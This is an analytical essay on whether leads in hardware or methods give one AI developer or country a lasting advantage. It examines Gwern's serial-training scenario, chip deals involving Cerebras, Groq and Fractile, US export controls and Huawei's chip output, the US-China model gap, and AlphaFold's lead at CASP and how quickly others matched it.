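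Software can also narrow the gap by making ordinary GPUs faster. *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026) tests TileRT, a program that aims for very high speed on these GPUs. Such software can get close to the limit set by a GPU's memory, according to Xie and colleagues, but it can't match the bandwidth of SRAM.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts at problems, has probably made speed more valuable in training too. Each adjustment to the model has to wait for a round of attempts to finish. An attempt of 100,000 tokens takes 17 minutes at 100 tokens a second and 50 seconds at 2,000. If the adjustments themselves took no time, about 2,600 rounds would fit in a month at the slower speed and 52,000 at the faster one.

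A developer with slow chips can partly compensate by running more attempts in parallel. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* notes that slow attempts on old hardware lead to larger batches. Each adjustment to the model then draws on more experience, but the model gets fewer adjustments. The value of serial speed depends on how much worse a few large adjustments are than many small ones, which probably varies by task.

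### Gwern's scenario of serial training

In *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks* (2024), the independent writer Gwern Branwen described what might happen if training became entirely serial. A new method might learn so much from each example that it beat today's methods even though it could not run across many machines. Developers might return to networks that process text strictly in order, or find that it works best to create one ideal training example at a time, based on what the model has just learned. Large batches would then add little, and most of the GPUs in a million-GPU data centre would sit idle.

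Gwern supposes that a fast chip takes one millisecond per training step and Nvidia's B200 takes 50. If the best model requires half a year of training on the fast chip, a rival with GPUs would need 25 years. Rivals would have to find fast chips of their own, accept enormous waste in trying to divide the work, or give up and rent their data centres to the leader.

Gwern put the probability of this change at under 25% and thought AGI would more likely arrive through very large GPU data centres. That is the probability of serial training, so the chance that one company would also get a lead of many years from it is lower still. A lead that long requires several things to be true:

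- The best method needs billions of steps that have to run in order.
- The fast chip is still 50 times quicker when it trains a model good enough to matter.
- Rivals can't get a comparable chip.
- Rivals don't learn the method or find another that works as well.

### How long the lead would really be

The 25-year figure depends heavily on the number of steps. Half a year at one millisecond a step is about 16 billion steps, whereas Gwern says that current language models train in hundreds of thousands of steps. With fewer steps, the same chip gives a much shorter lead.

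| Steps in sequence | Fast chip | GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 17 minutes | 14 hours |
| 100 million | 28 hours | 58 days |
| 1 billion | 12 days | 19 months |
| 16 billion | 6 months | 25 years |

Some people do expect training to move in this direction. aklein argues in *The Future of AI is Serial* that the transformer became dominant because it can process a whole text at once during training, and that this may be its fatal limitation. aklein expects developers to train for longer on fewer machines, because some problems can only be solved through many steps that each depend on the last. So far, developers have added serial work mostly by having models reason at length, while still running many attempts in parallel.

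GPUs could also share the work inside each step. Gwern accepts that a serial run might keep a few dozen or even a hundred GPUs busy, but the 25-year figure is based on one GPU's step time. If a group of linked GPUs finished each step ten times as fast as a single GPU, the rival would need two and a half years.

The evidence for a 50-fold advantage in training is thin. Gwern cites a Cerebras result for solving equations, in which each step took 28 microseconds, compared with about 2,000 on a cluster of ordinary processors. Gwern calls this more than 200 times faster, but the figures give a ratio of about 71. The other evidence is for inference, where the advantage over Nvidia's H100 is 20-fold.

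Training needs far more memory than inference. Common methods use about 16 bytes per parameter, so one wafer could train a model of fewer than three billion parameters. A trillion-parameter model would need more than 360 wafers, and each training step would have to pass through all of them and back. The CS-3 has a delay of five microseconds between wafers, so the network delay alone would be 3.6 milliseconds per step. Such a model would also be slower on GPUs, so the wafers might keep the same proportional speed advantage, but a fast result on one wafer doesn't show that they would.

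Rivals wouldn't start a 25-year run in any case. *The longest training run* (2022) estimated that runs longer than 14 to 15 months are overtaken by runs that start later with better hardware and algorithms. Even without better algorithms, a rival could move its run to newer GPUs as they appeared. If step times fell in proportion to gains in memory bandwidth, the run would take about ten years instead of 25.

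A rival could respond most quickly by buying the same chip. It would not need to match the leader's whole stock, because a serial run uses few machines. Xie and colleagues put the price of 40 Cerebras systems at over $20 million, which suggests that 360 would cost roughly $200 million, an amount any leading AI company could pay.

The method might not stay secret for long, either. OpenAI didn't explain how it had trained its first reasoning model, but four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model and its method. If rivals needed four months to work out a serial method and another year to get the chips, the leader would be 16 months ahead. The lead could last many years only if nobody else could buy the chip. Copying it would be slow, since Xie and colleagues consider the wafer design hard to replicate, and even Jalapeño, a more conventional chip, is taking about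 two years from concept to deployment.

### How the market responded

Liu's *What crash?* (January 2025) took up Gwern's argument and pointed out that serial training would make Nvidia's chips irrelevant to deep learning. That December, Nvidia bought access to a faster kind of chip, but for inference rather than training. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Reaches Technology Licensing Deal With Startup Groq* (2025) reported that Nvidia had paid to use Groq's technology in its own products and that some of Groq's executives would join Nvidia.

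CNBC put the price of Nvidia's deal with Groq at $20 billion and called it an acquisition, but the companies disclosed no terms. The licence is non-exclusive, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Nvidia Licenses Groq's Inference Tech, Hires Leadership*, and Groq continues as an independent company with its own cloud service. However, Nvidia hired Groq's founder, its president and several senior engineers and managers, so Groq is probably a much weaker competitor.

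Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) reported in January that OpenAI would buy 750 megawatts of computing from Cerebras, in stages through 2028, to get faster responses. By April the deal was worth $20 billion, according to Axios' *Inside Cerebras' IPO filing* (2026). That is about 40 times Cerebras's revenue in 2025.

OpenAI also has an option on another 1,250 megawatts. It lent Cerebras $1 billion and received the right to buy shares for almost nothing. Xie and colleagues calculate that these shares could amount to as much as 12% of the company. Dataconomy's *OpenAI announces $10B Cerebras deal for 750MW compute* (2026) adds that OpenAI had considered buying Cerebras and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is an investor in the company.

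This is close to Gwern's recommendation to buy some Cerebras machines and options on more. Gwern thought a company spending over $100 billion on hardware should be willing to pay at least $100 million for such insurance. OpenAI has committed about 200 times as much because it already has customers for fast answers, but it would also have the machines if serial training arrived.

Anthropic turned to a younger company, the British start-up Fractile. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic in early talks to buy DRAM-less AI inference chips* reported their first discussions in the spring of 2026. *Fractile in talks to raise at a $6.5bn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reported that by August the two had an initial agreement for about $250 million of chips. That is less than a thousandth of Anthropic's total computing commitments.

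Fractile's chips won't be ready until 2027, and accounts of the design conflict. Tom's Hardware describes memory on the chip itself, while *Fractile's $720M Series C and the UK bid for AI inference silicon* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) describes a different kind of memory stacked on top of the processor. Investors nevertheless valued the company at $7 billion in November, up from about $1 billion in May (Pattanaik, 2026, *UK AI chip start-up Fractile raises $720m at $7bn valuation*). Anthropic is also helping to design its own inference chip, reportedly with Samsung as the manufacturer. *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs* (Martindale, 2026) calls this part of a "multi-chip" strategy.

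### Whether the deals spread the advantage

The effect of a deal depends on the buyer's business. Nvidia sells chips, so it has a strong incentive to offer Groq's technology to any company that can pay. The deal therefore spreads fast inference among AI developers, though it leaves them with fewer independent suppliers. Developers that previously had to rely on a start-up for Groq's speed can now order the technology from the company that already supplies most of their chips.

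An AI developer that buys up a chip maker's output has the opposite incentive. OpenAI's agreement with Cerebras restricts Cerebras from selling some products and services to certain named competitors. OpenAI's orders also take up much of what Cerebras can deliver until 2028. But Cerebras's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists Amazon's cloud business and two organisations in Abu Dhabi, G42 and a university, among its other important customers. Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud provider, so some of OpenAI's rivals may be able to rent Cerebras machines from it, depending on how far the restrictions reach.

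The British government has a different reason to invest in Fractile. Two state-backed funds joined the company's November funding round, partly to reduce dependence on overseas suppliers, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). The announcement doesn't mention any right to the chips, and Fractile's first large customer is American. The investment could therefore bring Britain jobs and profits without giving it faster AI than anyone else.

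For inference, the deals have so far spread the advantage more than concentrated it. Serial training would be different, because Groq's chips can't train models and Cerebras has few obvious substitutes. If a serial training method appeared, OpenAI would have the largest claim on the right machines. It could exercise its option or try again to buy Cerebras. Gwern expected the winner of such a race to do that to monopolise the supply. The lead would last longest if OpenAI acted before rivals understood why it wanted the chips.

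## Chinese AI chips under export controls

A company that wants a fast chip to itself has to buy up the supply, but a government can ban sales to rivals. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. These export controls are the closest thing to an experiment on whether a lead in hardware becomes a lead in AI, though a messy one, because many American chips have reached Chinese companies anyway.

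### The controls in late 2026

The 2022 rules covered more than finished chips. *Defying Moore*, a study in *Communications of the ACM*, explains that they effectively barred China from buying any chip as capable as Nvidia's A100 of 2020, whoever made it. They also covered the equipment, design software and foreign factories needed for 7-nanometre chips. (Nanometre figures are labels for generations of manufacturing, and a smaller number means a newer process with smaller transistors.)

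The US has since both loosened and tightened its limit on chip sales. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, from the generation before Blackwell. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies had to wait several months to order it, and then could do so only for certain institutions and uses. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from that generation in its third quarter. By November it had stopped shipping them and left them out of its forecast.

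Chinese companies could also rent chips they weren't allowed to buy, as long as the chips were in another country. An American rule announced on 16 November 2026 addresses this gap, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. The rule aims to stop companies based in China and other countries under American arms embargoes from training advanced models on American chips abroad. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that chip exporters and data centres must check who owns and controls their customers. Advanced chips sold to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, because the US government thinks buyers there are more likely than usual to pass them on.

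### Why factories are harder to copy than designs

OpenAI designed a competitive first chip in about a year, but it could then order the chip from TSMC and the memory from the usual suppliers. Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, can't do either. It depends increasingly on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, and CXMT, the country's largest memory maker.

SMIC's main handicap is lithography, the step that prints a circuit's pattern on the wafer with light. Export controls keep the most advanced machines out of China, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese equivalents until after 2030. SMIC can print finer patterns with older machines by going over the same layer several times, but this slows production and raises costs and the risk of errors. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process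 that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. Because both companies will improve their processes, Epoch AI expects the twofold gap to last until at least 2030.

A less mature process also spoils more chips. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the share of dies (individual pieces of silicon) that work is roughly

share that work = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of a die and D is the average number of defects per unit of area. Suppose there is one defect for every four square centimetres. About 19% of dies measuring 665 square millimetres would work, but 37% of dies measuring 400. Huawei made almost exactly this change between its 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, and the Ascend 950 of 2026. Epoch AI thinks the likely reason was to get more working dies out of SMIC, since TSMC had reportedly made many of the earlier ones.

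Memory is an even tighter limit. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies, and Chinese HBM is two generations behind the best. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 by drawing on several sources of memory.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
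| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled HBM |

Only about one chip in six will have Chinese HBM, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up the foreign stockpile this year.

### Whether better design can make up for older factories

*Defying Moore* asks whether a specialised chip made on a 12-nanometre process, which the controls leave open to China, could match the best chips from newer factories. It starts by estimating how much a newer process is worth. Some of an AI program's running time goes on arithmetic, some on waiting for memory, and some on other delays. If r is the share of each and s is how much faster a newer process makes it, Amdahl's law becomes

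speed-up = 1 / (r₁/s₁ + r₂/s₂ + r₃/s₃)

Going from a 12-nanometre to a 3-nanometre process makes arithmetic about 14.5 times faster, because 6.7 times as many circuits fit in the same area and each runs about 2.2 times as fast. The study assumes that time spent on memory stays the same, since chips made on old and new processes can use the same memory. A language model that spends 64% of its time on arithmetic, 26% on memory and 10% on other delays runs only 2.9 times faster overall. By the same calculation, going from 7 to 3 nanometres makes it 1.45 times faster.

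A 2.9-fold gap is small enough for a better chip design to close, and the study proposes one called Galileo. The chip consists of many identical tiles, each with a simple processor, a unit that does the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, and a share of the chip's memory. A small controller in each tile sends data to the tiles that will need it, so their processors don't have to request it and wait, as they do in most chips. The controller can also send one copy to several tiles at once. The design leaves out GPU circuits that AI doesn't need, such as those for very precise arithmetic.

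The results come from a simulation. The researchers recorded the operations in six standard AI programs, for tasks such as recognising images, transcribing speech and processing text. They then modelled how long two versions of Galileo would take to run those operations and compared the times with Nvidia's results on real chips.

| | G7 compared with Nvidia A100 | G5 compared with Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|
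| Process | 12 nm and 7 nm | 12 nm and 5 nm |
| Chip area | 498 and 840 mm² | 830 and 840 mm² |
| Memory | 16 and 40 GB | 32 and 80 GB |
| Inference speed | 2.5 times | 1.4 times |
| Training speed | 2.2 times | 1.1 times |
| Work per unit of energy | 6 to 7 times | 3.0 to 3.8 times |

The comparison with the A100 is encouraging for China because G7 is a much smaller chip with about the same peak speed, and it outperforms the A100 by keeping its circuits busy. G5's result against the H100 is much closer. G5 is already about as large as a chip can be, and it was slower than the H100 at training BERT, the only text model in the test.

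BERT is also tiny by current standards. A model with a trillion parameters stored as 8-bit numbers fills a terabyte, so its weights alone would need 32 G5 chips but only 13 H100s. The simulation covers training on a single machine, while developers train leading models on tens of thousands of chips that have to exchange data constantly. It also doesn't estimate how many working chips a factory would get from each wafer. Software is a serious hurdle for any new design, according to the study.

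The assumption about memory is the most doubtful for China. A chip made on an old process can still use fast memory, but Huawei is short of HBM. Galileo would help somewhat, since G7 uses two stacks of HBM where the A100 has five, but a country with few stacks still can't build many chips of any design.

### Huawei's chips and how many it makes

Huawei's chips are much further behind than the study's estimate of 1.45 times suggests. According to Epoch AI, the Ascend 950 performs 2 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, compared with 13.5 quadrillion for Nvidia's B300. The B300 is therefore 6.75 times as fast, a lead of about four years at the recent growth rate for performance per chip. With 8-bit numbers, the 950 is half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

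The two estimates measure different things. The study compares chips of equal area, but the B300's two main dies have about twice the area of the 950's. The study also counts time spent waiting for memory, and Huawei trails by less in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic. The 950DT can read 4 terabytes a second, half the B300's rate. If the 950DT sells for $20,000 and the B300 for $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, they offer equal memory bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 can still do 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar.

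These are rated speeds, and Epoch AI thinks the gap in real use is wider because Nvidia's software is more mature. Tom's Hardware ranks the 950PR higher, between the H100 and the H200. That ranking is hard to reconcile with the chip's memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second, less than half the H100's.

Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips by linking more of them together. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, while one of Nvidia's racks links 72. This works only if Huawei can make enough chips, and Nvidia's are both better and more numerous. Epoch AI compares the two companies' output by converting each chip into the number of H100s it equals.

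| Estimated output in 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100 equivalents | 0.88 million | 23 million |

Huawei's output is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, or at most 6% at the extremes of the estimate. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, also estimated 4% for 2026, even though it assumed Huawei would make two million chips.

China has more total computing capacity than its own chip production implies because Chinese companies bought many American chips, legally and otherwise. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including China's own chips. The United States therefore has about seven times as much total capacity as China.

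### How far ahead American models are

The gap between the best American and Chinese models is much smaller. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, estimates this gap by identifying which earlier American model a new Chinese model matches. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

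| Estimate | Period | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, best models from each country | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | about 8 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | about 6 months |

Epoch AI also found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. This is a related measure because the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

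Some sources give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look even smaller. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found a difference of 2.7%, and ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence's June figure of 6%. These percentages depend heavily on which tests are included. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one set of school mathematics problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

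Developers can't prepare for private benchmarks, so these are usually a better guide to a model's ability than public ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open-weight models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones.

The American lead seems to have grown in late 2026. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability when it was released in July, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). By 8 December no Chinese model was in the top ten. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reports that the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. The gap had been four points in January.

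Part of that change comes from a new version of the index, which gives more weight to unpublished questions and to long tasks for AI agents, where Chinese models are weaker. But the gap also grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by seven and the best Chinese score by one. The increase reflects only a few releases, so the next strong Chinese model could reverse much of it.

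### Why a large gap in computing has produced a small gap in models

The gap in computing capacity looks more like the gap between models when both are measured in time. The world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025. At that rate, the United States had a seventh of its present capacity, or about what China has now, about 21 months ago. That lag is about three times the usual gap between models.

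Chinese companies have also trained good models with much less computing than American companies used. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, and that OpenAI used about 16 times as many for GPT-5, released three months earlier. GPT-5 scored 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145, a difference equal to about four months of progress. xAI's Grok 4 scored 147 with perhaps 120 times as much computing as Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI labels the figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, but even if they are several times too high, the extra computing gave OpenAI and xAI a fairly small advantage in scores.

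China's computing shortage is also less severe than the domestic totals imply. Epoch AI leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It also estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's total. Trade records support the idea that some came through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

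Open publication helps followers more than leaders. A company that reads how someone else trained a good model can skip the failed experiments, which use a lot of computing power. Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, so they can learn from one another. The law professor Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that AI capabilities spread too quickly for any lead to last. As evidence, he says the gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. The later record doesn't support so strong a claim, since individual advances have spread within months but the American lead has lasted for years.

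Nathan Lambert, a researcher who follows open models, was surprised that the lead hadn't grown by mid-2026 even though American companies had bought more chips (Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026)). He added that closed models tend to be more reliable and useful than open ones with similar scores, so the scores may understate the lead.

### Distillation

A developer can also learn directly from a rival's model through distillation. It sends the stronger model many questions or tasks, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This gives the developer worked examples of skills that the rival may have spent heavily to develop. Distillation requires only ordinary access to the stronger model, so chip controls don't prevent it.

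OpenAI and other American companies have accused Chinese developers of distilling their models. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competitors.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much distillation has helped Chinese developers, because a model that learned from another model's answers can score about the same as one that learned from published methods. Huxiu lists barriers to distillation, along with the shortage of computing power, among the difficulties these developers face, which implies that distillation had been useful to them.

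Kimi K3's uneven abilities are indirect evidence of distillation. It ranked near the top on general ability, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the newest leading models at hacking tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation. A model that learns by imitation will be weakest where it has few examples, and American companies try to block many hacking requests, which would leave little hacking to imitate. But training mainly for popular benchmarks could produce the same pattern.

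Distillation is more useful for staying within a few months of the leader than for overtaking it, because the follower needs a better model to copy. The follower also depends on the leader being willing to sell access. If an American company kept its best model for its own use, it would lose income, but rivals could no longer learn from the model's answers.

### Where the hardware lead still matters

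Even if China and the United States had equally good models, the United States could run about seven times as many copies on similar hardware. A country short of chips has to choose between serving customers, running experiments and training its next model. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI. Weaker demand and lower prices could explain some of this gap, so it isn't a direct measure of the chip shortage.

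Chinese models have also lost much of their reputation for low prices. Huxiu reports that GLM-5.4 scored 42 on Artificial Analysis's index at $5.08 a task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01. One model's price is weak evidence about a whole country, but better chips let a company charge less for the same work.

The hardware gap will probably widen. Huawei plans to double its chips' speed in each of the next two generations, mostly by putting more silicon in each package. It doesn't plan to stack layers of circuits vertically in its AI chips until 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to do so with a much denser process. Epoch AI expects that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as China can make for Huawei, and will get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. With only Chinese memory, Huawei would therefore produce about 1% as much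 computing power as Nvidia. Smuggling in another ten times that amount of memory would raise the figure to only about 11%.

Chinese companies are losing some of the ways they made up for the chip shortage. Huawei's foreign stockpile is running out, Nvidia has stopped its licensed sales, and the November rule targets rented chips. If Chinese models are still only about half a year behind in 2028, that will be much stronger evidence than we have today that a country can keep up in AI without matching its rival's hardware.

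## AlphaFold and protein structure prediction

The apparent size of the American lead in AI models depends on the tests used. A lead in protein structure prediction is easier to measure because researchers in the field have held the same blind contest every two years since 1994. DeepMind's AlphaFold won in 2018 and won again in 2020 by a far wider margin.

### The task and the contest

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids (the sequence) from DNA, but measuring the shape of one protein can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind's protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* (2020). In 2020 databases held about 180 million sequences but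 only about 170,000 measured shapes. A program that could work out the shape from the sequence would save a lot of laboratory work.

The contest is called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). Its organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have just measured, or are about to measure, but have not made public, so contestants cannot tune their programs to the answers. The organisers send out the sequences, and contestants usually have three weeks to reply. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured shapes without knowing who made the predictions (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*).

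The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* defines it as the average of the percentages of the protein's amino acids that the prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 angstroms of their true positions. An angstrom is a tenth of a nanometre, a little less than the width of an atom. If the four percentages were 40, 60, 80 and 100, the score would be 70. A random guess scores 20 to 30, a score above 50 usually means that the overall shape is right, and a prediction that scores about 90 is as accurate as many laboratory measurements.

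### How far AlphaFold jumped

The hardest proteins in the contest are those with no known relative whose shape a program could copy. *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13* (automatic-ally, 2018) reports that the best average score on them was about 40 in 2016 and that AlphaFold raised it to about 58 in 2018. DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) reports that AlphaFold 2, a completely rebuilt system, reached a median of 87 in 2020. MIT Technology Review puts AlphaFold's lead over the next group at about six points in 2018 and 25 points in 2020.

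Across all the proteins in the 2020 assessment, easy and hard, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4. Other groups did better on only four of the 96 targets, according to Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*. The organisers worried that DeepMind had cheated. One assessor, Andrei Lupas, therefore set an extra test, a protein whose structure his laboratory had failed to solve for almost ten years. The laboratory then solved it using AlphaFold's prediction.

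Converting these jumps into years of progress requires knowing how fast scores rose before them. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who had entered his own program in the 2018 contest, estimated in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) that AlphaFold's gain was about 1.8 times the average gain per contest since 2012, or roughly "two CASPs in one". If 18 points was 1.8 times the average, the average was ten points per contest, or five points a year. But AlQuraishi says that scores had barely moved in the ten years before 2012. If those years are included, the rate falls to about 1.4 points a year.

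| Earlier rate of progress | AlphaFold, 2018 | AlphaFold 2, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points a year (2012 to 2016) | 1.6 years ahead | 3.8 years ahead |
| 1.4 points a year (about 2002 to 2016) | 11 years ahead | 18 years ahead |

The jumps exceed AI Impacts' ten-year threshold only at the slower rate of progress. The recent, faster rate is the better guide, because new methods had clearly ended the stagnation by 2016. However, it is based on only three contests, and nearly all of the progress came between the last two. Academic groups made that gain, which was about as large as AlphaFold's in 2018 but received little press coverage.

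Assuming a constant rate probably also understates the 2020 jump, because the last points on a scale that ends at 100 are the hardest to gain. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), AlQuraishi recalled that after the 2018 contest he had not expected scores above 90 for most proteins until the late 2020s. MIT Technology Review reports that he expected the progress made between the 2018 and 2020 contests to take ten years, which would make AlphaFold 2 eight years early. This is one expert's guess, but he had studied the trend closely and had taken AlphaFold's first success into account.

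The practical improvement was larger than the improvement in score. A biologist who had a prediction with a score of 60 often still had to measure the protein's structure. About two-thirds of AlphaFold 2's predictions were competitive with measurement, so they could replace measurement for many purposes. This supports Yudkowsky's point that an almost finished technology can be worth much less than a finished one. But AlphaFold 2 did not lead on every measure. AlQuraishi's program was less accurate but up to a million times faster, returning a structure in seconds when AlphaFold 2 could take days.

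### What produced the gain

Both versions of AlphaFold relied heavily on evidence from evolution. Two amino acids that are far apart in the chain can touch once the protein folds. If a mutation changes one, the protein may work properly only if another mutation changes the other to fit. Positions that have changed together across many related proteins are therefore probably close together in space. Academic groups had developed this method over the previous decade and had started using neural networks to find the patterns.

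Most earlier programs predicted only whether each pair of amino acids touched. The first AlphaFold estimated the probability of various distances between each pair, then adjusted the protein's shape step by step to fit those estimates as closely as possible. Jinbo Xu's group had published a related method of predicting distances a few weeks before the 2018 results, and Yang Zhang's group, which came second, had a more sophisticated way to turn predictions into a shape. AlQuraishi thought a combination of the two methods might have rivalled AlphaFold. He attributed about half of AlphaFold's improvement to new ideas and half to better engineering of the neural network.

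AlphaFold 2 uses more of the evolutionary evidence than earlier programs did. Those programs reduced the related sequences to statistics about pairs of positions, which loses information about larger groups of positions. AlphaFold 2 works on the sequences themselves and uses attention, a technique also found in language models, to learn which parts matter. A second network then turns the result into a position for every atom. *AlphaFold 2 is here* describes how the system feeds its predicted structure back to the start several times to refine it.

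DeepMind also trained all the parts together to get the final shape right. A program that predicts distances as a separate step can produce an impossible set, such as two atoms 10 angstroms apart that are each 3 angstroms from a third. Training on the final shape discourages such errors. AlQuraishi ranked the use of full sequences as the most important change and joint training as the next, but he was partly guessing, because DeepMind had released few details when he wrote.

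Computing power was a smaller advantage. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on public data for a few weeks, using the equivalent of 100 to 200 GPUs. A large company or a well-funded research institute could have afforded that.

### Why an outsider overtook the specialists

AlphaFold's team in 2018 had about ten researchers, mostly experts in machine learning rather than proteins. They beat dozens of academic groups, some of which had worked on the problem for decades. AlQuraishi attributes this mainly to organisation. Academic groups kept their discoveries secret until each contest ended, so the field combined its best ideas only once every two years, while colleagues at DeepMind could share results constantly.

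Universities also had few professional software engineers, and their students and junior researchers needed individual credit and soon moved on. DeepMind's staff could spend years on one shared goal, and eighteen people were joint first authors of the 2020 summary of AlphaFold 2. Drug companies had the money to do the same and more reason than Google to care about proteins, but AlQuraishi says they had spent almost nothing on the general problem.

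Many people cared about protein structure prediction, but nobody had made the kind of investment that Christiano's case for smooth progress relies on, so a rich company could make a sudden advance. The problem also suited DeepMind because it had a clear measure of success and plenty of public data. AlQuraishi pointed out that few other problems in biology have both, which suggests that a newcomer would find it harder to take a sudden lead on most of them.

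DeepMind's team were outsiders, but they built on earlier work. According to couteiral's *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, the sudden breakthrough of 2020 owed much to a decade of slow progress. *AlphaFold at CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2019) likewise traces the first AlphaFold to two academic ideas: using evolutionary evidence and interpreting it with neural networks.

### How long DeepMind had the advance to itself

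AlphaFold's 2018 lead lasted less than two years. DeepMind explained the method at that year's conference and later published it with some of the code, and other groups copied parts of it. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that several groups had passed AlphaFold's 2018 level by the 2020 contest. Even the programs that ran without human help and had only 72 hours were about as good as the best entries of 2018.

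AlphaFold 2's 25-point lead on the hardest proteins lasted months. It would have lasted five years at the earlier rate of progress, when the runner-up's score rose by about ten points between 2018 and 2020. DeepMind gave only an outline of the new system at the 2020 conference, which AlQuraishi criticised as falling short of academic standards. But the outline helped the runner-up, David Baker's group at the University of Washington, build a program called RoseTTAFold, released in mid-2021. It was much better than earlier academic programs, though not quite as accurate as AlphaFold 2.

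DeepMind published the full method and the code to run it on 15 July 2021, seven and a half months after announcing the result. By then it had had the system for more than a year, since the contest took place in mid-2020. A year after publication, it released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, nearly all those known. The most successful entries at the 2022 contest all built on AlphaFold, according to Nature's *After AlphaFold*. OpenFold, an academic project that AlQuraishi helped to lead, rebuilt AlphaFold 2 and included training code, which DeepMind had not released, so that others could train new versions.

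DeepMind was less open with AlphaFold 3, which it announced in May 2024 together with Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company it had launched within Google's parent company. AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA and possible drugs. At first, outsiders could use it only through a website that barred commercial work and accepted few drug-like molecules. In September, the American start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1, which performed about as well in Chai's own tests. DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code in November but made the trained model available only for academic research. Within days, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, a model of similar accuracy that companies could use freely.

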